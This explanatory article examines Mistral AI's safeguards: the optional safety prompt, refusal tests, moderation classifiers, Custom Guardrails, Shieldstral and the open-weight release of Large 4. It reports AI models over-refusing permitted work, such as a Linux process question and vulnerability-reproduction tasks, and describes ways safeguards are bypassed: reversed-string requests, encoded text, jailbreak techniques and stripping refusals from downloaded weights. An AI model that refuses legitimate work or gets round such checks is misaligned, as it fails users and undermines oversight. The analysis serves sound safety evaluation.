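# Mistral AI's safety approach: optional guardrails, moderation classifiers and open weights

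## The optional safety prompt and the places where a safeguard can act

Mistral AI is a French company that develops large language models, AI systems that respond to text with text. It publishes the weights (trained parameters) of many of these models so that others can download, run and modify them. It also sells access to models on its own servers through an API, which lets customers' software send requests and receive answers. The company raised €3 billion in September 2026, Euronews reported in *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026). Mistral valued itself at more than €21 billion in its announcement of the round, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

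Many people use Mistral models through products built by others. Mistral leaves much of the choice of safeguards to the deployer, which is the developer or organisation that builds the product or runs the model on its own machines. A safeguard can act in the model's training, in the instructions the model receives, or in a separate filter around the model.

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service chatbot on a Mistral model, and someone asks the chatbot to write a message that will trick pensioners into giving up their card details. If the bank has installed a filter, the request goes through it first. The filter's moderation classifier, a separate model that scores text for kinds of harmful content, might give the request 0.9 for criminal activity. The bank has set a threshold of 0.5, above which a score counts as a violation, so its software blocks the request before it reaches the chatbot's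 model.

If the bank has no filter, or the classifier scores the request too low, the request goes on to the model. The bank may have given the model a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before a conversation to steer its answers. The prompt might tell the chatbot to discuss only banking and to help with nothing unlawful. The model processes the instructions and the request together, and the instructions make a refusal more likely. Without them, whether the model refuses depends on its training. A developer can train a model on examples of harmful requests and suitable refusals until it tends to decline such requests on its own, a tendency known as built-in refusal. If the model still doesn't refuse, it writes the message, but the bank could catch it before it reaches the user. Mistral's *Implementing System-Level Guardrails with Mistral API* includes sample code that scores candidate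 answers for harm and falls back on a default safe reply.

Mistral's first ready-made safeguard, a setting called safe_prompt, was an instruction to the model. Instructions and training only change how likely the model is to write something. A filter produces a score, and ordinary software can act on that score every time.

### How safe_prompt works

The setting grew out of a dispute over Mistral's first model, Mistral 7B, which the company released in September 2023 by posting a download link. The safety researcher Paul Röttger compiled 178 questions with the model's answers. Drawing on these and its own testing, 404 Media reported in *$260 Million AI Company Releases Undeletable Chatbot* that the model would discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing and give instructions for suicide. Röttger complained to the outlet that "safety was not evaluated or even mentioned" in Mistral's announcements.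 Mistral then added a note that Mistral 7B Instruct, the version trained to follow instructions, had no moderation mechanism. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) had shared the unsafe answers with Mistral. They report in *XSTEST* that the company described the model as intentionally unmoderated and created a guardrail prompt as the moderated alternative. The prompt was in Mistral's documentation by 5 October 2023.

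According to Mistral's *Safe Prompt* documentation, developers can turn on the optional safety prompt with one line of code that sets safe_prompt to true in an API request. Mistral's server then adds a four-sentence system prompt before the developer's messages, and the model the developer chose answers as usual. The most concrete of the four sentences reads "Avoid harmful, unethical, prejudiced, or negative content." In the others, Mistral asks the model to be caring, respectful and truthful, to be as useful as it can while staying secure, and to favour fairness and a positive tone.

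Nothing in this procedure checks whether the model followed the safety prompt. The weights stay the same, no second model reads the request or the answer, and the deployer receives no score. If the model does not follow the instruction, the harmful answer arrives in the same form as any other. Failure to follow instructions is a known weakness of system prompts in general. Developers rely on these prompts for guardrails and content policies, but Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* that models often fail to apply the relevant guardrails or to resolve conflicts between the system prompt and the user.

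In January 2024, Mistral noted in its *Changelog* that an earlier version of the documentation had given the wrong name for the safety prompt setting, safe_mode instead of safe_prompt. On the same day, it announced that the API would begin rejecting unsupported settings, which it had previously ignored without warning. Judging from these two notes, a developer who had copied the wrong name would have sent every request without the safety prompt and seen no error.

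### What the tests measured

Mistral states in its documentation that, with the safety prompt on, its models declined every adversarial prompt it tried. The figures behind this claim come from *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), which reports that the instruction-following model declined all 175 unsafe prompts in the test. The paper also reports how the safety prompt affected helpfulness on MT Bench, which grades a chat model's answers on a ten-point scale. The average score over ten runs fell from 6.84 to 6.58. With the system prompt that Meta wrote for its Llama 2 models, the same model scored 6.38, so Mistral's prompt lowered the score by a little over half as much.

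Mistral's example was the question of how to kill a Linux process, a routine way of stopping a program. Mistral 7B answered it correctly with the safety prompt on. Llama 2 13B Chat, running with Meta's prompt, refused on the grounds that terminating processes was unethical. With the system prompts off, both answered correctly. Mistral later repeated the demonstration in its documentation with a larger model, Mistral Large, which also answered.

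These results are thin by present standards. Jiang and colleagues do not explain how they judged a refusal, or whether they settled the wording of the safety prompt before seeing how the model handled the 175 questions. Outsiders could not easily check, either. In *On-demand answers available?*, a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user Quetzalcoatl-homotopy quoted an earlier version of the documentation, in which Mistral offered the model's answers only "on demand", and asked what that meant in practice.

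Röttger and colleagues ran a more informative test of the same four-sentence safety prompt. They wrote 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to build a weapon in the game Minecraft, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. They asked Mistral 7B Instruct all of them with and without the prompt, then sorted the answers by hand, classing those that mixed refusing with answering as partial refusals.

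| Share of answers (%) | No safety prompt | With safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe questions: full refusal | 23.5 | 87.5 |
| Unsafe questions: partial refusal | 12.5 | 9 |
| Unsafe questions: full compliance | 64 | 3.5 |
| Safe questions: full refusal | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Safe questions: partial refusal | 0.8 | 9.2 |
| Safe questions: full compliance | 98.4 | 81.2 |

The short prompt had a large effect, but it did not produce the perfect record that Mistral had reported. With the prompt on, the model still complied fully with seven unsafe questions, including requests for instructions for theft and fraud. The failures followed no sensible pattern. The model refused to justify discrimination against Romani or non-binary people but readily justified discrimination against disabled and trans people.

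The Linux example is a single question about a word with a harmless second meaning, and the model handled questions of that type well, refusing two of 25. It did worse on requests made safe by their setting, such as a film or video game, fully refusing seven of 25. It refused one user who asked how to blow up a fake hospital for a film. Röttger and colleagues attribute such errors to oversensitivity to particular words, and they judged system prompts a "crude and inconsistent" way to steer the models they tested. They acknowledged that better prompts and more capable models might do better. The refusal counts are for one small model from 2023.

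Neither test is strong evidence of how a model would fare against an attacker who adapts. Even with no failures on 175 questions, the true failure rate on similar questions could be up to about 1.7%. (With no failures in n trials, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) At that rate, someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about an 82% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can also read each refusal and reword the request, or look for a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model past its safety rules. A fixed list of questions contains only the attacks its compilers had thought of. The questions in *XSTEST* were single English sentences with no follow-up, yet Röttger and colleagues still found cases where a minimal change of wording flipped a model from refusal to compliance. They conclude that a test of this sort can demonstrate a model's weaknesses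 but cannot establish its strengths.

### Asking the model to sort text

In the same 2023 paper, Mistral described a second use of prompting, which it called self-reflection. The deployer asks a general-purpose model to classify either a user's request or an answer the model has already produced. The text is judged acceptable or placed in one of three groups: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified advice on matters such as law or medicine. The example prompt that Mistral later published in its documentation instead lists and describes physical harm, economic harm and fraud. The model must reply with only the category, or with "not moderated" if the text is safe. Mistral tells developers to adjust the categories, and many will need to, because its description of economic harm includes gambling and payday lending.

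Unlike safe_prompt, this procedure gives the deployer a label to act on, and a few lines of code can block any text labeled harmful. Jiang and colleagues reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% on a balanced test set, counting acceptable prompts as the positives. At those rates, given 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 harmful prompts, the model would pass about six of the harmful ones and label 44 of the acceptable ones harmful.

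Deployers seldom see equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages in real traffic. If 100 of 100,000 messages were harmful and the same rates held, the model would catch about 99 of them and wrongly flag some 4,400 harmless ones. A bank might accept that and send the flagged messages to its staff, but the operator of a busy public chatbot probably could not.

*Maybe I Should Not Answer That, but…* (2025) reports that standard models such as Mistral's can assess the safety of an input effectively when given the right prompt, but still frequently produce unsafe answers. This gap between recognising harmful requests and refusing them is a good reason to make classification a separate step. The self-reflection prompt did this with a general model, but the reply was a single word, so the deployer had no score on which to set a threshold. In November 2024 Mistral released a model trained for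 classification, and argued in *Mistral Moderation API* (2024) that system-level guardrails are critical to protecting deployed products.

### Deprecation, and the case for and against an opt-in default

Mistral has deprecated safe_prompt and advises developers to use Custom Guardrails instead, a feature that lets them specify in an API request which moderation scores should block it. Mistral's changelog lists Custom Guardrails under 12 March 2026 but has no entry for the deprecation. Because the deprecation notice recommends Custom Guardrails, its current version probably dates from that day or later. The old setting is still in the *Chat Endpoints* reference, with a default value of false.

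Mistral chose that default deliberately. When it released its Mixtral 8x7B model in December 2023, it warned in *Mixtral of experts* (2023) that without a moderating prompt the model would "just follow whatever instructions are given." On *Model weights*, a documentation page that lists models up to July 2025, the company described its open models as "not tuned for safety" and explained that it wanted users to test and refine moderation for their own purposes.

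There are good reasons to make the safety prompt optional. A novelist's writing assistant, a tool that helps moderators sort abusive posts and a homework helper for children need different limits, and Mistral cannot know which of them a customer is building. With the prompt on, Mistral 7B Instruct also refused, wholly or partly, nearly one in five of the safe questions in *XSTEST*. Those questions were written to provoke such mistaken refusals, so ordinary users would have met them less often, but a developer whose product involved crime fiction or video games would have noticed them.

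A setting that is off by default protects only the customers of deployers who know about it. A small firm that copied the basic example from the API reference in 2024 got no safety prompt, and nothing in the replies would have alerted the firm. Because uses vary, deployers should be able to switch the prompt on or off, but having it on by default would serve the novelist just as well, since turning it off takes one line of code. Needless refusals are also a less serious error than unsafe replies. Röttger and colleagues point out that such refusals make a model less helpful but do not obviously cause harm themselves, and they think some are worth tolerating if the model becomes significantly safer.

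The evidence suggests that Mistral 7B's safety prompt should have been on by default, at least in products open to the public. The prompt reduced full compliance with unsafe questions from 64% to 3.5% and lowered the MT Bench score by about a quarter of a point. However, such a default may reassure deployers more than it should, because nothing enforces it.

The case is weaker for recent models, because Mistral has strengthened their built-in refusals. *Hannibal Mistral*, a small 2026 study on the forum LessWrong, tested several of the company's models with 30 plainly harmful requests. Ministral 8B, from December 2025, refused 77% of them, and two models from spring 2026, Mistral Small 4 and Mistral Medium 3.5, refused between 93% and 97%. Deployers who add no safeguards therefore have more protection against blunt requests than they did in 2023. But Custom Guardrails are opt-in, as safe_prompt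 was. According to Mistral's *Moderation & Guardrailing*, the developer has to include the rules in each request or attach them to an agent, a preconfigured assistant whose conversations inherit them.

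## Moderation classifiers: the API, Custom Guardrails and Shieldstral

On 7 November 2024, Mistral launched a moderation model, a version of the small language model Ministral 8B that the company fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text. It runs on Mistral's servers, and deployers send it text through the Moderation API. Silicon Republic's *Mistral AI launches new API for content moderation* (2024) lists its nine categories: sexual content, hate and discrimination, violence and threats, self-harm, dangerous or criminal content, details that identify a person, health, finance, and law. For each category, the API returns a score and a flag, which is true when the score passes a threshold that Mistral chose.

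Alongside categories such as violence and self-harm, Mistral AI included health, financial and law to deal with harms from the model's own output, such as unqualified advice. A chatbot can suggest a drug dose or a legal strategy without a professional's training or any knowledge of the person's case. The categories cover requests for tailored advice as well as the advice itself, so ordinary questions can trigger them. In Mistral AI's tutorial *Explore and learn about Mistral's Moderation service*, a request for advice on investing in a technology start-up triggers the financial flag. A bank whose chatbot discusses money would have to ignore that flag, while a school might keep it.

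The API has two endpoints. One classifies raw text, such as a forum post. The other classifies the last message of a conversation in light of the earlier ones, which can show, for example, whether "How do I kill it?" refers to a frozen program or a neighbour's dog. Mistral trained the model on 11 languages in particular: Arabic, Chinese, English, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish.

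Mistral published its accuracy results on an internal test set as a chart. The chart gives each category's AUC PR, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags. The area summarises performance across all thresholds, and a perfect score is 1. Deployers cannot use it to work out how many mistakes to expect at the threshold they choose, and nobody outside Mistral can rerun the test because the company has not released the data.

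On 12 March 2026, Mistral released a second version, mistral-moderation-2603. It splits the old "dangerous and criminal" category in two, so a mountaineering app can allow talk of dangerous climbs while blocking talk of crime. It also adds a category for jailbreaking, bringing the total to 11. Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation* (2024) lists the first model at $0.10 per million tokens (fragments of words). Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2* (2026) lists the newer model as free and able to process up to 128,000 tokens at a time.

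Mistral AI's *Mistral Moderation 2411* tells users of the first version to switch. Mistral warns that rules based on scores can need recalibration when it changes the model, so users' old thresholds may not block the same messages.

### Custom Guardrails and the choice of threshold

A deployer who uses the Moderation API directly has to write code to send the text, read the scores and act on them. With Custom Guardrails, Mistral's server does this work. The deployer adds a list of categories to an ordinary chat request, with a threshold between 0 and 1 for each. The server runs the moderation model on the input first. If a score breaks a rule, the server returns a 403 (forbidden) error and the chat model never receives the message. A deployer can attach several sets of rules, and violating any one of them blocks the message.

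In the example in Mistral AI's documentation, the deployer sets a threshold of 0.1 for both sexual content and self-harm. A message scores 0.3 for sexual content and 0.05 for self-harm, so the server blocks it for exceeding the sexual content threshold. The error lists each score beside its threshold, so the developer can see which rule caused the block. If the threshold for sexual content had been 0.4, the same message would have gone through. A deployer might well choose 0.1 for a children's homework helper and 0.4 for a tool for romance novelists.

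Lowering a threshold catches more harmful messages but also blocks more harmless ones. The severity of this trade-off depends on how reliably the classifier scores harmful messages above harmless ones. If a novelist's love scene scores 0.3 and an attempt to solicit sex scores 0.25, any threshold that blocks the solicitation also blocks the love scene. Mistral chose its default thresholds for the best performance on its internal test set, whose mix of messages may be very different from a particular deployer's. A sensible way to choose a threshold is to label a few hundred real messages from the product by hand and see which ones each candidate threshold would block.

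The example request in the documentation sets thresholds for only two categories, and the sample error shows violence and hate with thresholds of 1.0, the value that disables a category. If the live service behaves like the sample, a deployer who lists only two categories gets no blocking in the others, so it is safer to list every category that matters.

Deployers must also decide what happens when the moderation service fails. If block_on_error is on, the server rejects any request it could not check, so the chatbot stops working during a moderation outage. If it is off, the request presumably reaches the chat model unchecked. Mistral turns the setting on in its sample requests, which is clearly right for a product open to children. A company whose engineers use a model to tidy up spreadsheets might prefer to leave it off so they can keep working.

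Custom Guardrails are firmer than safe_prompt, but rules attached to an agent are only a default, which a developer can override by sending different rules when starting a conversation. An organisation that wants one policy across several teams still has to control how those teams write their requests.

### The model's answers go unchecked

Custom Guardrails check only the input. The chat model's answer goes back to the deployer's software without a score, so a deployer who wants to check it must send it to the Moderation API in a separate call.

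This is a serious gap, because a harmless-looking request can produce a harmful answer. In an example from Mistral's tutorial, the user asks Mistral Large to reverse a string of letters that looks like nonsense, and the result is a message telling the reader to die. The Moderation API flagged the conversation for violence once it included the answer. A check on the input alone would have had to recognise the words backwards. The gap also fits poorly with Mistral's reason for covering medical, legal and financial advice, because the harm there comes from what the model tells the user, and Custom Guardrails can block only the question.

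Mistral AI publishes sample code for checking a model's answers. The code generates several answers to the same request and sends each one to the Moderation API together with the user's message. An answer's overall score is the highest of its nine category scores. The user sees the answer with the lowest overall score, or a fixed refusal if that score is 0.2 or higher. For example, if three answers had overall scores of 0.45, 0.12 and 0.30, the user would see the second. If the second had scored 0.25, the user would see the refusal.

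The recipe generates three answers and makes three moderation calls for every message, and the user has to wait for all of them. Developers also need to edit the code before using it, because all nine categories count towards the overall score. If a bank used the code unchanged, its chatbot would refuse to discuss money. Mistral tells developers to choose the categories themselves.

### An outside test of the Moderation API

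Most tests of moderation classifiers report F1, a single figure that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high, so a classifier cannot get a high score by flagging everything or almost nothing. F1 also depends on how common harmful messages are in the test. If a classifier catches 90% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, its F1 is about 92% on a test with equal numbers of each. If only one message in 20 is harmful, the same classifier's F1 is about 63%, because false alarms make up a larger share of what it flags. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, also reports the share of safe content that a classifier allows, which does not depend on that mix.

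In *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model*, Assoudi (2025) tested the first version of Mistral's moderation model on 630 online comments in Darija, the Arabic dialect of Morocco. About half were toxic. Mistral's model caught about 47% of the toxic comments and wrongly flagged about 16% of the clean ones, for an F1 of 58.8%. OpenAI's moderation service scored 58.9%. Claude 3 Haiku, a general-purpose Anthropic model working from a written prompt, caught 94% of the toxic comments but flagged more than half of the clean ones. A classifier from Typica.ai had the highest F1, 83.4%, but Assoudi founded the company, and its annotations went into the test data.

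That conflict of interest makes the winner's margin hard to trust, though it matters less for the comparison between Mistral and OpenAI. Mistral's low score is probably partly due to differing definitions. Assoudi counted plain insults as toxic, but Mistral has no category for them, and its hate category covers hostility based on protected characteristics such as religion or disability. Assoudi also relied on the API's ready-made flags, and a lower threshold might have caught more. Even so, a deployer who switched the service on for Moroccan users because Arabic was among its 11 languages would have got roughly this result.

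### Shieldstral: a policy written as a question

On 4 August 2026 Mistral released Shieldstral, a classifier without a fixed list of categories. A fixed list cannot fit every product. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* argues that material which suits a tool for security researchers could do harm on a site offering mental-health support. Shieldstral accepts images as well as text. It has 3 billion parameters, small enough for a single graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows commercial use. Channel Insider's *Mistral Unveils Shieldstral, a 3B AI Safety Model for Custom Content Moderation* describes it as Mistral's first moderation model with open weights. A deployer can therefore run it without sending anything to Mistral.

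Each request to Shieldstral has three parts: an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a query containing one yes-or-no question, and a document containing the content to check. A homework service could ask "Does this content promote physical violence?" about a pupil's message and then about the chatbot's reply. Shieldstral can therefore fill the gap that Custom Guardrails leave, but the deployer has to run the model and write the code that acts on its score.

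The score comes from the model's first step in answering. A language model assigns a raw number, called a logit, to every token it could produce next, and a higher logit makes that token more likely. Shieldstral needs only the logits for "yes" and "no", z_yes and z_no:

s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If z_yes is 2.0 and z_no is 0.5, then exp(2.0) is about 7.39 and exp(0.5) is about 1.65, so the score is 7.39 / 9.04, or about 0.82. This is above the standard threshold of 0.5, so the content counts as a violation. The score depends only on the gap between the two logits, here 1.5, and is exactly 0.5 when they are equal. A deployer who set the threshold at 0.9 would let this content through, because that score requires a gap of about 2.2.

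Mistral describes the score as calibrated, which would mean that about 82% of items scoring 0.82 are violations. Its published F1 results all use a threshold of 0.5, so they do not show whether the score is calibrated. Deployers should check any other threshold on their own data.

*Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral AI's documentation page for the model, recommends one query per policy, so moderating with many rules takes more work. Users can instead list all the categories in the instruction and ask whether the content is unsafe, but this gives one overall score and does not identify the broken rule. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applied Shieldstral to the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky and needed ten calls for each post, one per harm label.

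### Teaching the model to tell similar policies apart

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi et al., 2026), the technical report from Mistral's team, describes about 54.1 million training samples. Some 45.2 million are text from public datasets, 4.4 million are text that a language model rewrote for the purpose, and 4.5 million include images. Some of the public datasets label text only as safe or unsafe, while others use dozens of categories. The team turned every label into the answer to a yes-or-no question and varied the wording of the questions, so that the model would handle different phrasings of the same policy by different deployers. They also used a language model to check the labels and removed samples where its answer differed from the label.

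A model could do well on much of this data by learning to answer "yes" to any text that looks generally unsafe, but it would be useless for a custom policy. To address this, the team created contrastive pairs by asking a language model to rewrite a harmless text so that it violated one category but not a closely related one. The rewritten text appears twice in the training data, once with a question about the category it violates, where the correct answer is "yes", and once with a question about the related category, where it is "no".

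In one of the team's examples, the text encourages someone to set a building on fire while the people inside are asleep. The correct answer is "yes" if the question is about encouraging physical violence and "no" if it is about the neighbouring category. Because the text is the same, the model can get both answers right only by taking the question into account.

Unsafe images were harder to find, and the team could not simply generate them, so they varied the questions instead and wrote about 2,000 phrasings. Roughly 30% were reversed, such as whether an image is safe from violence, so that "yes" did not always mean the image was unsafe.

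To see what each kind of data contributed, the team tested the model at successive stages on questions about finely divided categories of harm.

| Stage of training | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no safety training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Public data | 90.8 | 46.0 | 61.1 |
| Public data and rewritten text | 75.9 | 95.0 | 84.4 |
| Final merged model | 92.0 | 85.7 | 88.7 |

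The base model scored zero because it never answered "yes". Training on public data alone produced a classifier that was usually right when it flagged something but missed more than half of the violations. With the rewritten text, the model caught nearly all violations, but about a quarter of its flags were wrong. For the final version, the team blended the weights of both trained models with a small share of a general instruction-following model. Precision rose to slightly above its level with public data alone, while recall fell by about nine points.

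The jump from 61.1% to 84.4% probably overstates the method's benefit somewhat. The team wrote the test questions by hand, but the same language models generated both the test texts and the rewritten training text, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with those models' style.

### How well Shieldstral performs

Calvi and colleagues report that Shieldstral averaged an F1 of 84.9% on public text benchmarks, level with GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open classifier from OpenAI with nearly seven times as many parameters. Matching a model of that size is impressive, especially as the larger model is slower because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8%, against 77.6% for the next best model, OmniGuard.

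Shieldstral does much worse in some languages than its averages suggest. For classifying users' prompts, its F1 was 91.4% in English but 77.9% in Arabic and 55.5% in Indonesian, where the OpenAI model reached 78.5%. Shieldstral did much better on models' replies in both Arabic and Indonesian. Mistral lists Arabic among the languages Shieldstral supports, but not Indonesian.

The team also built a test of unfamiliar policies, with 52 narrow categories of harm grouped under 12 broad ones. Shieldstral scored 91.3% and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B 94.1%. This test is fairer than the one in the table, because the team used different language models to generate its texts. The policies are only partly unfamiliar, however, because ten of the 12 broad categories have a counterpart in the training data, although none of the narrow ones matches a training category exactly. The result is therefore good evidence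 that Shieldstral can handle new wording and new boundaries for familiar harms, but weaker evidence that it can handle a different kind of policy, such as a bank's rule against discussing competitors' products.

Shieldstral sometimes scores higher on narrow questions than on broad ones. It scored 72.6% on questions about mass violence in general, but over 90% on the two components, genocide and violent threats. The same was true of state security (74.4%) and its components, espionage and terrorism. The pattern does not hold for every category, but when a broad question performs badly, policy writers could try several narrow ones.

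*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which introduces a rival classifier, provides the fullest outside comparison, covering 15 models including Shieldstral. On Aegis 2.0, a public benchmark, Shieldstral's F1 was 85% for prompts and 81% for replies, against 86.2% and 87.2% in Mistral's figures. The gap was wider on ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations with chatbots, where Shieldstral scored 61%, against the 84.1% Mistral had reported.

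Mistral does not appear to have inflated its ToxicChat score. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety fell by the same amount, from 72.2% in Mistral's comparison to 49% in the competitor's, so Shieldstral led it by 12 points in both. The two teams most likely set up the benchmark differently, perhaps with different shares of harmful messages. Shieldstral's lead over Nvidia's model is therefore more reliable than its 84% score, which a deployer should not expect on live traffic.

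In the competitor's tests, Shieldstral took a median of about 15 milliseconds per check, against 55 for Nvidia's model. It did less well against deliberate attacks. It caught 74% of English prompt injections, which are texts written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions, while Nvidia's model and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B each caught 83%. On another benchmark, S-Eval, its score dropped from 73% on plain harmful prompts to 61% on versions that used attack techniques. Mistral warns that encoded or transliterated text can make Shieldstral less reliable.

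## Open weights and who controls the safeguards after release

A moderation classifier protects people only if a deployer connects it to the model. While a model runs on Mistral's servers, the company can watch for misuse and change the service for every customer at once, but it can do neither for downloaded copies.

Mistral presents this transfer of control as the purpose of open release. When it published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its largest model, in October 2026, it promised developers and institutions "the power to own, customize, and control their AI." A hospital with its own copy could keep patient records inside the building, train the model on its own terminology and decide which requests the model should decline. With a hosted model, the provider makes the final decision about which requests to decline. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output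 model* (Franzen, 2026) reports Mistral's argument that businesses cannot depend entirely on closed providers, because their safety systems may refuse legitimate security work and their moderation policies can change.

A provider can also withdraw a model altogether. Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses that fear losing access to closed AI (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*). In its preview announcement, Mistral argued that losing a model during a security incident can itself become a critical risk. The argument is solid because a downloaded copy keeps working whatever Mistral or a government later decides.

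Open weights also allow more scrutiny because researchers can repeat a test on exactly the same model, whereas a provider may change a hosted model between tests. But the weights reveal little about how Mistral produced them. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* entry, on the model before Large 4, records downloadable weights but no information about the training data. An auditor could measure how often that model refuses harmful requests, but could not inspect the examples used to train it to refuse.

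The main objection to open release is that Mistral can't take a model back once others have copied it, though this permanence also attracts customers. If Mistral found a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, it could switch the model off that day, and it could close the account of a customer who used it for crime, but it can do neither for a copy on someone else's machine. Copies also spread quickly. Unsloth, which repackages open models, has posted a converted version of Large 4, *Mistral-Large-4-1T-A52B-GGUF*, with instructions for running it. That version would remain available even if Mistral deleted its own files.

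The cost of hardware limits this danger somewhat. *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the standard version of Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips, and a compressed version needs four chips of a similar class. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a state agency or a criminal group that can rent servers.

Attackers also have other models to choose from. Mistral reports that Large 4 scored 51% on the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests how well models find, reproduce and fix software flaws. That is below two open Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (57%) and MiMo-V2.6-Pro (56%), so withholding Large 4 would have denied attackers little. The problem with this defence is that every developer can make it by pointing to the others' models, and it fails for whoever releases the strongest model next.

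### What a download leaves behind

The safeguards described so far fare very differently once a deployer moves from Mistral's API to its own machines.

| Safeguard | Through Mistral's API | On the deployer's own machines |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in refusals | Active | Active unless someone alters the model |
| System prompt | The deployer writes it | The deployer writes it |
| Custom Guardrails | Active if the deployer adds them | Unavailable |
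| Moderation API | Available as a separate call | Available, but text leaves the deployer's machines |
| Shieldstral | The deployer can run it | The deployer can run it |
| Monitoring for misuse | Mistral can watch requests and close accounts | Only the deployer can watch |
| Safety updates | Mistral can apply them for everyone | The deployer has to install a new version |

Training builds refusals into a model's weights, so they remain after release. However, people who have the weights can modify the model so that it no longer refuses.

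Custom Guardrails work inside a request to Mistral's server, so they do nothing for a model running elsewhere. A deployer could still send each message to the Moderation API, but a hospital that downloaded the model to keep its records private would then be sending those records to Mistral. The hospital also cannot run that classifier itself, because Mistral does not publish the classifier's weights, according to rgb.ir's *What Mistral AI builds*. Shieldstral solves this problem for deployers who want a filter, but it cannot restrain someone who downloaded the model to misuse it, since that person would not install it.

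Many people will use Large 4 without downloading it or dealing with Mistral. Cornelißen lists OpenRouter, Nvidia and Microsoft Foundry among the services that offer it. A company that hosts the model can monitor requests and block abusive customers much as Mistral can, but the host, rather than Mistral, decides how strict that supervision is.

### The release of Mistral Large 4

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4 through its API on 6 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. In the meantime, it had security companies, vetted partners and state authorities red-team a version with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities, trying to make it do harm.

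This was a sensible way to prepare for an irreversible release. Testers who face a strict filter learn mostly about the filter, which doesn't constrain an attacker who has the weights. The plan's weakness was that Mistral kept training the model during the roughly three weeks of testing. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line coding, rose from 28% to 41%. The testers' findings from the first week therefore described a less capable model than the one Mistral published on 29 October.

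When Mistral released the weights, it acknowledged that it had noticed Large 4's potential to help with real attacks, according to Antipov (2026) in *Нейросеть для защиты, которую можно использовать для атак*. In the requests Mistral monitored, the model had refused attempts to attack live targets. The company said it would keep tightening the safeguards, and Cornelißen reports that it would do so over the coming months.

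That reassurance depends on monitoring, and Mistral cannot monitor downloaded copies. Cornelißen points out that the promised improvements will reach people who run the weights themselves only if they install new versions, and that an attacker has every reason to keep the old one. Mistral could have finished strengthening the safeguards before publishing, and its decision not to is the hardest part of the release to defend, even though users could have removed stronger refusals too.

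Mistral's licences do not give it control over a model's safeguards after release. It released Large 3 under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use, but wrote a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, for Large 4. Cornelißen describes it as a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. Anyone may use, alter, retrain and redistribute the model, including commercially, as long as they pass on the licence notice. But companies that sell access to models as a service, by letting customers send their own inputs to a hosted model or control its settings or training data, need a separate agreement with Mistral for any commercial use.

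A bank may run Large 4 internally or build it into its app without asking Mistral. Cornelißen finds no further conditions on ordinary products, so the licence apparently doesn't require the bank to keep the model's refusals or add a filter. The exception for hosting companies protects Mistral's hosting income. It could also improve safety, because Mistral could require safeguards in its agreements with those companies, but an attacker running a private copy would not need an agreement.

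Along with the weights, Mistral published some test results, including the refusal figures discussed below, and comments from companies that had tried the model. The consultancy Booz Allen, for example, said that Large 4 matched other frontier models at detecting vulnerabilities in source code. Such comments help buyers decide whether the model is useful, but the public can't learn from them what harm the testers managed to get out of it with moderation reduced. A detailed technical report was still to come when Mistral released the weights, and LeMagIT judged in *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) that the release revealed little about the model's qualities and flaws.

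### Do refusals hinder defenders?

Suppose a software team receives a report that a specially made file can crash its server. The team needs to build such a file to be sure that the flaw is real and, after writing a patch, that the patch works. But the same file could also be the start of an attack, so an AI model that refuses to make one hinders both attackers and defenders.

Mistral's evidence that this happens in practice comes from one part of the Cyber Index, in which a model must reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then patch it. The preview version of Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model. Mistral reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. The released version of Large 4 scored 79% on what appears to be the same test, level with MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open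 weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

These scores are good evidence that strict refusals are a drawback for any security team that relies on those two models set up as they were in the test. They do not rank the models by skill, since a model that declines to start gets no credit for what it could have done. Mistral itself attributes its lead to a practical advantage.

Defenders don't necessarily need open weights, because a closed provider could check who its customers are and give security teams a less restrictive model. Antipov reports that Mistral is preparing such a model, a variant of Large 4 for intrusion testing and simulated attacks that will be available only to vetted corporate partners. These partners may test only their own systems or systems whose owners have expressly agreed. Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral AI ouvre à Orange Cyberdefense l'accès anticipé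 à une version spécialisée* (2026) reports that the French security company Orange Cyberdefense has early access.

Unlike vetting, open weights give defenders access that no provider can revoke. But they also weaken the vetting, because someone Mistral turned away could download the public model and remove its refusals. The checks therefore protect only whatever extra skill the specialised variant has.

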